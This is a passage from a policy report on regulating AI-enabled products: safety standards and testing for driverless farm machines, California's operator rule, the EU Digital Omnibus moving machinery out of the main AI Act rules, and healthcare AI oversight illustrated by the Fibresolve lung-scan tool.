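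The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Parts 2 and 4 of ISO 18497 are probably the closest equivalent in farming. Engineers can also put a detector's performance directly into a risk calculation. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that treats crops with light. It represents the vehicle, its perception system and any people nearby as three linked models, and uses a program called PRISM to calculate how likely each outcome is. Developers can use such a model to compare a better and more expensive detector with a more elaborate warning system before they build either. The results are only as accurate as the probabilities they enter, so the missing incident data are a problem here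 too.

### Better tests and a description of the field

Manufacturers themselves think the existing tests are inadequate. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes a workshop held in early 2024 by VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, and AEF, a foundation for farm electronics. Participants concluded that the specifications in ISO 18497 were insufficient for autonomous farm machines to enter the market safely. ISO had not yet published the 2024 edition, but participants were presumably looking at a draft of it rather than the 2018 edition, because some of the test cases came from a Japanese protocol dated 2021. Companies that want to sell driverless machines had no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap, although an agreed test would help them if they were sued after an accident.

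VDMA and AEF set up a working group on sensor tests, which started with standards from other industries. IEC 61496 covers protective sensors such as the light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks a beam. This works well in a factory, where the protected zone is fixed, the light is steady and the machine should stop for anything that enters. In a field, wheat would break the beam, and dust, fog and mud would interfere with it. Happich and colleagues consider IEC TS 62998, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, more valuable for farming because it deals with outdoor use. But it doesn't describe particular crops or farm jobs, so the group planned its own list of measurements, accuracy requirements and test objects, along with a list of field conditions that affect detection. It wanted to publish at least a technical specification through ISO. The paper describes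 these plans but reports no test results.

Any such test needs a definition of the conditions in which the machine has to pass. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for writing one. Developers list the permitted conditions under four headings: the farm process, the scenery, the environment, and moving objects such as people and vehicles. Anything they do not list is outside the ODD. They then write short scenarios, compare them with the list, and change one or the other until the two agree. The farm process heading is the main addition to carmakers' methods. A harvester changes its own operating conditions as it works, turning wheat 40 to 60 centimetres high into stubble of 5 to 25 centimetres.

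The paper works through two invented examples. In the first, a tractor cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, except in rain or snow. After six scenarios, the ODD has narrowed to German fields with slopes of at most 10%, no snow or frozen ground, visibility of at least 50 metres, one model of tractor and one implement. The second example, a wheat harvest, starts by assuming that the only people in the field are inside machines. Scenarios with a dog walker and with spectators holding umbrellas show, before anyone has built a machine, that this assumption is unrealistic and dangerous, so people on foot go onto the list.

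The cultivation example also shows the danger of an ODD that excludes conditions the machine can't detect. In one scenario, a very tall person is at the edge of the field, and the developers exclude people of 2 metres or more from the ODD because the imagined software might classify them as trees. A maker can exclude fog because the tractor can measure visibility and stop. Tall people can't be excluded in the same way, since the tractor would have to recognise them as people to detect that it had left its ODD. If a regulator accepted the exclusion, the documentation would be consistent, but the tractor might still run someone over. Felske and colleagues present both examples as highly simplified illustrations, and they did not test a machine.

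### Ratings that do not convert

Because each industry wrote its own version of functional safety, each has its own ratings.

| Standard | Field | Levels, lowest to highest | Basis for choosing a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849 | Machinery, mostly in factories | Performance levels a to e | Severity, frequency of exposure, chance of avoiding harm |
| ISO 25119 | Farm machinery | Agricultural performance levels a to e | Severity, exposure, controllability |
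| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity levels A to D | Severity, exposure, controllability |

The letters are not interchangeable across sectors. In a factory, level e corresponds to a range of hourly failure rates, which an engineer can match to SIL 3 in IEC 61508. Level e for agricultural machinery depends on a combination of circuit design, component lifetimes, self-diagnosis and software practice. The highest level for cars is D, which comes with a stricter hardware target than level e in factories.

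For example, a tractor maker may want to buy a radar that its supplier has already certified to level B for cars. No official table converts this into an agricultural level, so the maker has to go back to the supplier's data and repeat much of the analysis. Some of this repeated work is useful, because the car rating may assume clean roads, short trips and a driver who can take over, while the tractor has no driver and works long days in dust. The rest is duplication, such as new paperwork on the same circuit board.

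Farm standards do not entirely avoid the problem of mismatched scales. Part 1 of ISO 18497 refers to both ISO 13849 and ISO 25119, and Happich and colleagues also expect manufacturers to analyse their systems in line with both. A robot that moves between a packing shed and an orchard could plausibly need a rating under each standard. Automation levels don't match either. Felske and colleagues combine the SAE levels with ISO 18497's approach by placing machines on a chart with one axis for driving and another for farm work, because a single number would not distinguish a machine that only drives itself from one that also decides how to thresh.

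### Injuries and the Californian rule

No published study has compared injuries on driverless farm machines that follow ISO 18497 with injuries on machines that don't, and there is barely any data for such a study. Shutske, a farm safety specialist who advised a Californian committee on autonomous tractors, told the committee that injury records for the new machines "do not exist" and that US data collection systems had only recently changed to record incidents with farm robots.

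Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence Rates of Agricultural Machine-Related Injuries in South Korea*, used insurance records to count 2,061 injuries involving ordinary machines between 2014 and 2020, or 6.1 a year for every 1,000 machines. If driverless machines halved that rate, researchers would need about 7,700 machine-years of data for driverless machines, and as many for ordinary ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The vineyard pilot that The Mendocino Voice describes has six robots, so it would have to run for almost 1,300 years. A useful study would need to pool data from many farms, and at present it would be hard to count the driverless machines. The agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County told The Mendocino Voice that the county keeps no inventory of them and learns about new ones from farmers, field days and public announcements.

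California also shows what happens when a regulator wants evidence that the standards do not provide. Staff of the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board noted in 2022 that US federal rules do not specifically address driverless farm equipment, but a California rule effectively does. The rule dates from 1977 and requires an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power, according to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. The operator may stand elsewhere on the machine only if it goes no faster than 2 miles per hour and the controls are within 10 feet. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, has since clarified that a driverless tractor may run if no workers are in the zone of danger. In practice, this limits the machines to empty fields, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors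 meets stiff pushback*.

The industry has twice asked the board to change the rule. In May 2019, the board rejected a petition from equipment manufacturers after Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study" on safety. In 2022, it rejected another from Monarch Tractor, a California start-up, as premature. Board staff had noted in their evaluation that consensus standards for highly automated farm machines existed, but the board chose to wait for results from a trial with Monarch's tractors. Cal/OSHA had approved that trial in August 2021 for two employers and up to five years, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. In November 2025, Monarch filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers.

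An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions and state agencies then met three times, most recently in August 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that labour unions wanted data from Californian workplaces, but that the existing rule made it illegal to collect that data. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reports that he had raised this problem at the first meeting. By the end of August 2026, the board had not given notice of any new rule.

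Miiller speaks for growers who want the rule changed, and the two worker organisations that the newspaper asked about the impasse did not reply. The impasse is perhaps less complete than he suggests. Growers can already run tractors in empty fields and record breakdowns, false stops and departures from the planned route. But they can't learn there how often a tractor fails to detect a real person, and that should be tested with dummies rather than a picking crew. A type-C standard with a required detection rate and a fixed set of dummy tests, in dust and crops as well as on bare ground, would give the board something to check before it let driverless tractors work near people. The annexes of ISO 18497 contain example procedures for such tests, but there is still no required detection rate.

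## Why did the EU take machinery out of the main AI Act rules?

The EU took machinery out of the main AI Act rules mainly because manufacturers persuaded lawmakers that they would have to prove the safety of the same AI twice, under both the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change. Machines will still have to meet AI requirements, but the European Commission first has to rewrite those requirements as machinery law by August 2028.

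### How Section B works

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where hardly any of the Act does. For Section B products, Article 2(2) now leaves only the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and a group of closing articles that mostly amend other laws. The detailed duties reach manufacturers only when the Commission writes them into the sector's own law, as DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) explains. (DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include 120 large corporations, and it campaigned for the move.)

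Penalties differ too. A manufacturer in Section A risks fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. A machine maker will instead face the penalties each member state sets under the Machinery Regulation.

### From the proposal to the law

The overlap goes back to 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together. Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reports that members of the European Parliament separated the two so that the machinery law could take effect sooner. They also wanted an outside body to assess machines that use AI. The EU therefore had AI rules for machinery a year before it adopted the AI Act.

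The European Commission did not originally plan to remove the overlap this way. When it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it was mostly worried about delay, because national authorities, assessment bodies and harmonised standards were all running late. The proposal's title listed the AI Act and a civil aviation law as the laws to amend, but not the Machinery Regulation. KAN, the German workplace safety commission, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

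On 28 April 2026, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, talked for 12 hours without reaching a deal, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* attributes the failure to a dispute over AI in products that sector safety laws already cover. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) adds that the two sides disagreed about a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and that the Parliament blamed the Council for not compromising.

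According to a position paper by VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, the Council's presidency offered a way to switch off AI Act duties that a sector law already covers, a deadline for guidelines, a narrower definition of "safety component", and a guarantee that manufacturers could keep their choice of assessment procedure. The deal of 7 May included versions of all four. It also granted industry's request to take products out of the main AI Act rules, but only for machinery. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

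### AI rules already in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), uses its own terms for AI, covering safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers cannot certify these themselves, so an outside body must assess them, whether a supplier sells the safety component separately or the manufacturer builds the system into a machine.

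Annex III of the regulation sets the technical requirements. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An autonomous mobile machine must stay inside a protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. These rules address the hazards of a driverless farm machine much more directly than anything in the AI Act, but like the Act, they set no minimum detection rate.

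The two laws overlap on some duties and not on others.

| Duty | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023 | Must the Commission now add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Quality criteria and checks for bias | A description in the technical file, where appropriate | Yes |
| Records | Keep logs for at least six months | Keep data on safety decisions for one year | Yes |
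| Human control | Design the system so that people can oversee it | People can correct the machine at any time | Yes |
| After sale | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | Act on, and report, machines found to be dangerous | Yes |
| Informing workers | Employers inform staff and their representatives before use | No such duty | No |

The term "self-evolving" is the weak point of the regulation. Many manufacturers train a detector and freeze it before selling it, so it doesn't evolve afterward. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, a frozen detector could be exempt from the outside assessment. The *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* also warns that different readings of which products are covered could affect how companies design a machine's safety architecture.

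The same question affects the AI Act, because a system is high-risk under Annex I only if the product needs an outside assessment. A narrow reading could therefore exclude frozen detectors from the Machinery Regulation's special procedure, the high-risk category and the new requirements the Commission must write. This problem existed before the Omnibus, which did not solve it.

According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the request, industry associations also asked the Commission's expert group on machinery to delay the outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject. Companies may well need guidance on an unclear term, but the request weakens the argument that machinery law already deals with AI, because it would have postponed the main part of that law that covers AI.

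### What the Commission has to write

The Commission now has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a law that it adopts alone under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The delegated act has to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also has to reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

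These requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council each have two months to reject the act, and either can extend that period by two more, but neither can amend the text. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028.

That would be very late for manufacturers. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI. Most thought it typically took 12 months to comply with a single technical standard. If machine makers need a similar period, the Commission should finish the text by the summer of 2027.

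No draft of the act appears to be public as of early December 2026. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article by ETUC officials, says the Commission has "launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation, but this may just refer to the task the Omnibus gave the Commission.

The Commission's January 2025 request for machinery standards covers AI-powered safety features and builds on the general standards for the AI Act, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025). Machinery committees therefore still depend on the general standards, which are late. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can get a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements by following the AI Act's standards, but only once the Commission has cited them.

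### How the other sectors avoid duplication

Medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products in Section A remain under both the AI Act and their own laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. These acts can affect the technical requirements and most duties of the companies that supply the system, but they must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

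The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Assessment bodies will be able to apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law allows it. A body already approved under a product law can start assessing AI if authorities have checked its competence, but it must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option for products with AI if they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

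Section A has the stricter wording. The Commission can limit a duty there only if the product law provides "equivalent or higher" protection, while the machinery act's protection just has to be "consistent" with the AI Act. "Consistent" gives the Commission more room to leave something out, though the difference may not matter.

### Where the €600,000 figure comes from

On the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) announced that manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment". It said this would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year, a figure based on the study by Kilian and colleagues.

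The study contains no such total. Its summary puts compliance costs at €100,000 to €300,000 a year. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, lists three components in a note to her article: €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff (Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*). In the study, these figures come from different kinds of company. The operating cost is the top of a range that legal technology companies reported, and the certification cost is one medical technology company's estimate. The staff cost is roughly what AI providers expected to pay for compliance staff, a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees, according to the study. None of the figures comes from a machine maker. Adding them also counts staff twice if the legal technology companies included staff in their annual costs,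 as they probably did.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published two months before the deal, breaks the same total down differently, into staff, certification, and 10–20% of management time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000, which leaves the other €300,000 for management time. At 10–20% of their time, the managers would have to cost the company €1.5–3 million a year, which seems implausible for Bonefeld-Dahl's example of a company with 50 workers.

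The joint statement also cites an older estimate, from the Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, of up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Unlike the €600,000, this estimate is for one small firm rather than a sum of figures from several. But both are costs of complying with the AI Act, not costs of duplicated work, and machine makers will have to do much of that compliance work anyway once the Commission's delegated act applies. If a fifth of the work duplicated what machinery law already required, taking machinery out of the main rules would save €120,000, even using DIGITALEUROPE's €600,000 total.

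The term "double conformity assessment" is also misleading, because manufacturers faced two sets of requirements but not necessarily two assessments. Article 43 of the AI Act already required manufacturers of products covered by Section A to use the assessment procedure in their product law and to include the AI requirements in it.

DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 paper made the better argument that existing assessment bodies were not clearly authorised to check the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer that needs an outside assessment can't sell its machine if no body can provide one, however little the assessment costs. Taking machinery out of the main rules helps because the bodies that assess machinery will no longer need separate approval under the AI Act, though they will still need people who understand machine learning.

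Bonefeld-Dahl also gives the example of a factory where animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could distinguish people from other objects. It abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require, including extra documentation, evidence on bias and monitoring after sale.

This is some evidence that the rules discourage useful products. But a light barrier stops the machine for anything that crosses it, while the camera could mistake a crouching worker for an animal and let the machine continue, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for test evidence. Most of the requirements that deterred the company are also among those the Commission has to transfer, so the move may not save the next such project.

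### Objections from workers' organisations

Trade unions opposed the move throughout the talks. The day before the deal, industriAll Europe, a federation representing seven million workers, sent a letter titled *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). In it, the federation pointed out that the AI Act already let companies combine the two sets of requirements in one assessment.

The federation asked for a binding guarantee that workers' protection would not fall, an assessment of the effect on worker safety, and evidence that the existing arrangement was a disproportionate burden. The requirement of "consistent" protection partly meets the request for a guarantee.

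The ETUC officials mainly object that machinery is in limbo until 2028. This is overstated, because machine makers would have had no AI Act duties before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Act's duties for products had not started, and the Omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Section A as well. The Machinery Regulation's own AI rules will apply from January 2027.

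The risk is that the Commission misses its deadline. Under Section A, the duties start on 2 August 2028 even if the Commission hasn't finished its preparatory work, but for machinery they can't start until the delegated act exists. Late preparation was one of the reasons for the Omnibus, so another delay is quite possible.

The ETUC officials give the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation requires a record if the system counts as self-evolving, but only so that the manufacturer can show national authorities that it complies. That rule gives a workers' safety representative no right to see the record.

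Workers also lose a right to information. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That article no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine, and it is not on the Commission's list. General workplace safety law still requires employers to tell workers about the dangers of their equipment, a duty that partly overlaps with Article 26.

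The effect on fundamental rights is harder to judge. The Commission can add only "health and safety requirements" to machinery law, while the AI Act's data rules also deal with discrimination. A detector that misses people with darker skin more often is also a safety problem, so a safety rule can cover it. If an employer uses a machine's camera to evaluate workers' performance, the system is still high-risk under Annex III, which the move does not affect. But machinery law may not cover unfair treatment that injures nobody and falls outside Annex III.

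Specialist safety bodies have been more reserved than the unions. KAN describes the change without supporting or opposing it. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, considers the change meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and expects the result to depend on what the delegated act contains.

### A tractor, a weeding robot and a medical device

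Nothing changed for the driverless tractor, because its law, Regulation 167/2013, was in Section B from the start. The AI Act's full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists that regulation among the laws the Act amended. The Commission has to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components for tractors, but it has no deadline.

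Suppose a self-propelled weeding robot, which counts as machinery, uses one AI model to find weeds and another to stop for people. The person detector is clearly a safety component. The weed detector probably isn't, because the Omnibus excludes systems that only improve performance or automate a task, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Before the change, if the person detector counts as self-evolving, it would have needed an outside assessment from January 2027 and had to meet the AI Act's duties from August 2027. The assessment requirement still starts in January 2027, but the additional requirements, such as those on training data, now come from machinery law and may not apply until August 2028.

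The diagnostic tool stays in Section A if device law requires an outside assessment. Its developer gets an extra year, until August 2028, and may be excused from some duties if the Commission decides that device law already covers them. DIGITALEUROPE complains that the deal left medical devices out even though the Commission had proposed a solution for them in December.

So the robot will have a deadline for its AI requirements and the tractor will not, even if both use the same camera to detect farm workers.

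### Duplication, conflict and gaps after the move

The move reduces duplicated work for companies that make only machinery, though it probably saves them much less than €600,000. A supplier that sells one person-detecting camera for weeding robots, lifts and tractors gains less, because it now has to follow machinery law, the AI Act and tractor law. If the Commission words the machinery requirements differently from the AI Act, the supplier may need to document the same tests in two ways.

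The change also removes some potential for conflict, since one law will set the technical requirements for a machine. But the AI Act still determines which machines have high-risk AI, and the two laws define "safety component" differently. VDMA wanted the AI Act to adopt the machinery definition, which leaves out components that a product needs to function. Lawmakers did not accept this, so machine makers must still use both definitions.

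The change could leave a gap in the rules if the delegated act is late or omits something. VDMA itself warned during the talks that a halfway solution could cause more confusion than keeping the original rules. Lawmakers could have prevented a gap from a late act by adding a sentence that applied the AI Act's duties to machinery from 2 August 2028 unless the delegated act was already in force.

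## Does healthcare guidance close gaps or add another layer?

Health rules close some gaps that general AI rules leave open, mostly before a product goes on sale and when its maker changes it. Health guidance for use inside hospitals is much more like a general framework. It lists sensible tasks but sets no thresholds for passing, and many hospitals have too few staff or patients to carry them out. The EU also has a second layer of rules, because the Digital Omnibus left medical devices under both the AI Act and medical device law.

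### The main instruments in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI devices in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025. Nearly all makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that 510(k) does not require prospective tests on people, so many AI devices reach hospitals with little or no clinical evaluation.

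FDA has written two guidance documents on AI for these routes. One covers predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get advance approval for later changes to its model. FDA finalised it in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. The other is a 67-page draft on the whole life of an AI device (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft includes plans for detecting data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Drift happens when patients, scanners or record-keeping change until the data no longer resemble what the model learned from. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the document was still a draft in May 2026, and FDA has put the final version on its B-list, for topics it will reach if resources allow.

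The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) tries to align national rules. Its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles, which Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call practically identical to a list that the US, Britain and Canada published in 2021. The principles contain no numbers, but they cover mistakes that are typical of medicine. For example, developers should keep training and test data independent by patient and by site, because a model can look accurate if it is tested on patients whose other scans were in its training data. Developers should also test the doctor and the software together, since a doctor may trust the software too much. In April 2026 the forum published a longer draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle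 Management*, with an appendix of common evaluation metrics and a chapter on retiring a product.

In the EU, the Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), published answers to common questions about how device law and the AI Act fit together. The group, made up of member state representatives, wrote the document with the AI Act's board. The answers are not legally binding.

These documents are mainly for manufacturers and regulators. The main text for American hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI's members include health organisations and technology companies. The two organisations reviewed NIST's AI RMF and other frameworks, and CHAI describes its work as adapting industry-agnostic frameworks to health.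 The result is close to a sector profile, although neither organisation calls it one.

### A lung scan reader before sale

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, is a useful example of how these rules apply to a product. It analyses chest CT scans and estimates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors must distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases. Experts often disagree about the scans, and the surgical biopsy that can resolve the disagreement is risky. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, through the De Novo route, as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests.

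The general American rule at this stage is NIST's Measure 2.5, which lets the developer choose the evidence and the pass mark. FDA can refuse a product if the evidence is too weak. IMVARIA supported its application with a study, PUFAIR, and set the pass marks in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) gives these as more than 30% for sensitivity (the share of IPF patients the tool flags) and more than 80% for specificity (the share of other patients it clears).

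PUFAIR included 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of them with IPF. Specialist panels made the reference diagnoses, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. Fibresolve flagged 34 of the 83 IPF patients (41.0%) and cleared 188 of the other 217 (86.6%). The same version had reached 67% and 90% on IMVARIA's own development data, so a hospital relying on those figures would have expected too much of the tool. Part of the fall in sensitivity came from thick-slice scans, which are harder to read, but sensitivity was only 55% even on the thin-slice scans for which IMVARIA designed the tool.

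A pass mark of 30% is defensible, though it looks low, for an aid that doctors use before a biopsy. A patient the tool misses can still have the biopsy, while a false alarm could lead to the wrong treatment. This argument fails if doctors treat a negative result as reassurance, which is why IMDRF wants the doctor and the software tested together.

In the EU, a tool like this would need an assessment by an outside body under device law, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. Device law already requires clinical evidence representative of the intended use. The AI Act adds detailed duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. MDCG acknowledges that the device rules "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", so at this stage the general law fills gaps in the sector law too.

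### Changing the model after sale

AI products change more often than most medical devices, and traditionally a significant change has required a new regulatory application. General frameworks help little with this. NIST's Manage 4.1 lists change management as part of a monitoring plan but doesn't specify how much worse a new version may perform than the old one.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. FDA reviews this plan along with the original application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes within the plan need no new application, though other modifications can still require one.

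IMVARIA used such a plan to make a fairly large change in Fibresolve's second version without a new application. The first version uses only the scan. The second adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. If those data are missing, the software falls back on the first version.

The plan required the second version to meet the original pass marks and to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more compared with the first version. For sensitivity, the original pass mark is the stricter test. With 83 IPF patients, a version has to flag at least 33 of them to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its sensitivity is above 30%. The first version flagged 34, so an update that IMVARIA tests on the same patients can flag only one fewer and still pass.

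Version 2 passed. It flagged three more IPF patients than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not improve detection of early disease.

This is much more specific than anything in a general framework, but it has weaknesses. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, using data from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. If a company tests every update on one set of patients, it may gradually select versions that suit those patients. Tests on old scans also can't show whether the model works with today's scanners. IMVARIA's staff helped write the study, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

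Most makers have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one for 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. The other makers must either leave the model as it is or ask FDA about each significant change.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. If an assessment body has checked a planned change in advance, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment. MDCG adds that such a change should not count as a change to the certified device under device law either, which removes a possible conflict between the two laws. But the Act's provision is for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. IMVARIA retrains Fibresolve itself and then locks it, so it is unclear whether the provision would cover an update like version 2. Machine makers have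 a similar problem with the word "self-evolving". MDCG expects future EU guidance on change plans to build on work by IMDRF.

### In the hospital

A hospital that buys Fibresolve needs to know whether the product works on the hospital's own scanners and patients. NIST's framework covers this in general terms. Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor a system's behaviour in use, and under Manage 3.1, they monitor risks from products they buy. The AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and tell the provider about problems.

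The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI has seven headings: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. Some of its advice is more useful than the general items. It recommends that before buying a tool, a hospital ask the vendor how the tool was tested, in which populations it was checked for bias, and whether the vendor will validate it on a local sample. The contract should settle who monitors the tool. The guidance also advises hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, and to report AI errors through their existing safety channels.

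Much of the rest of the guidance restates general rules. Hospitals should regularly validate and test AI tools "for relevant performance and reliability", which is hardly more precise than Measure 2.5. The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity, sample size or interval between checks. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) criticizes the consent provisions for similar vagueness. Hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant", but doctors don't normally ask permission for each instrument they use, and the guidance does not explain when AI is different.

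A hospital that wants to run the test may also have too few patients. If Fibresolve's true sensitivity is about 57%, as it was for version 2 on thin-slice scans, the hospital would need about 94 patients with confirmed IPF to measure it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A hospital that confirms ten cases a year would need more than nine years, and IMVARIA would probably have changed the model by then.

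Checking for bias is harder still, because the hospital needs enough patients in each group. Even PUFAIR, the study behind the product, was too small to show whether it works equally well for patients who aren't White. In that study, 85.7% of the patients were White, so at most about 43 were not, and perhaps a dozen of those had IPF. Hospitals often can't look up this information for other products either, because only 15.5% of the public summaries for AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity.

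According to a survey that Palmieri and colleagues cite, 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey results came out in early 2025, before the Joint Commission's guidance, so they are a baseline for judging the guidance's effect. No study has yet measured whether the guidance has led hospitals to test more.

Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues expect small community hospitals to buy standard products and trust the vendor, because an independent bias audit may be beyond their means. They suggest the guidance may be only an aspiration for these hospitals.

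So far the Joint Commission has not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Instead, it launched a voluntary certificate in June 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The Joint Commission assesses whether a hospital has suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* points out that it does not certify individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a poor product. Large hospitals will find the certificate easier to get, although small ones probably need more help.

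The guidance could still affect hospitals through the courts, which may treat it as evidence of reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues think this could put hospitals that cannot afford to comply in a difficult position, though courts may take their resources into account.

They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing boards to have examined doctors' competence, but there is no equivalent for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test products for everyone. The Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it, partly over concerns that an industry-heavy coalition would become an unofficial regulator. A central laboratory could collect the 94 IPF cases that one hospital can't. Hospitals would still have to check for local problems, such as an old scanner, but that takes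 far fewer cases than measuring sensitivity from scratch.

### Monitoring and missing reports

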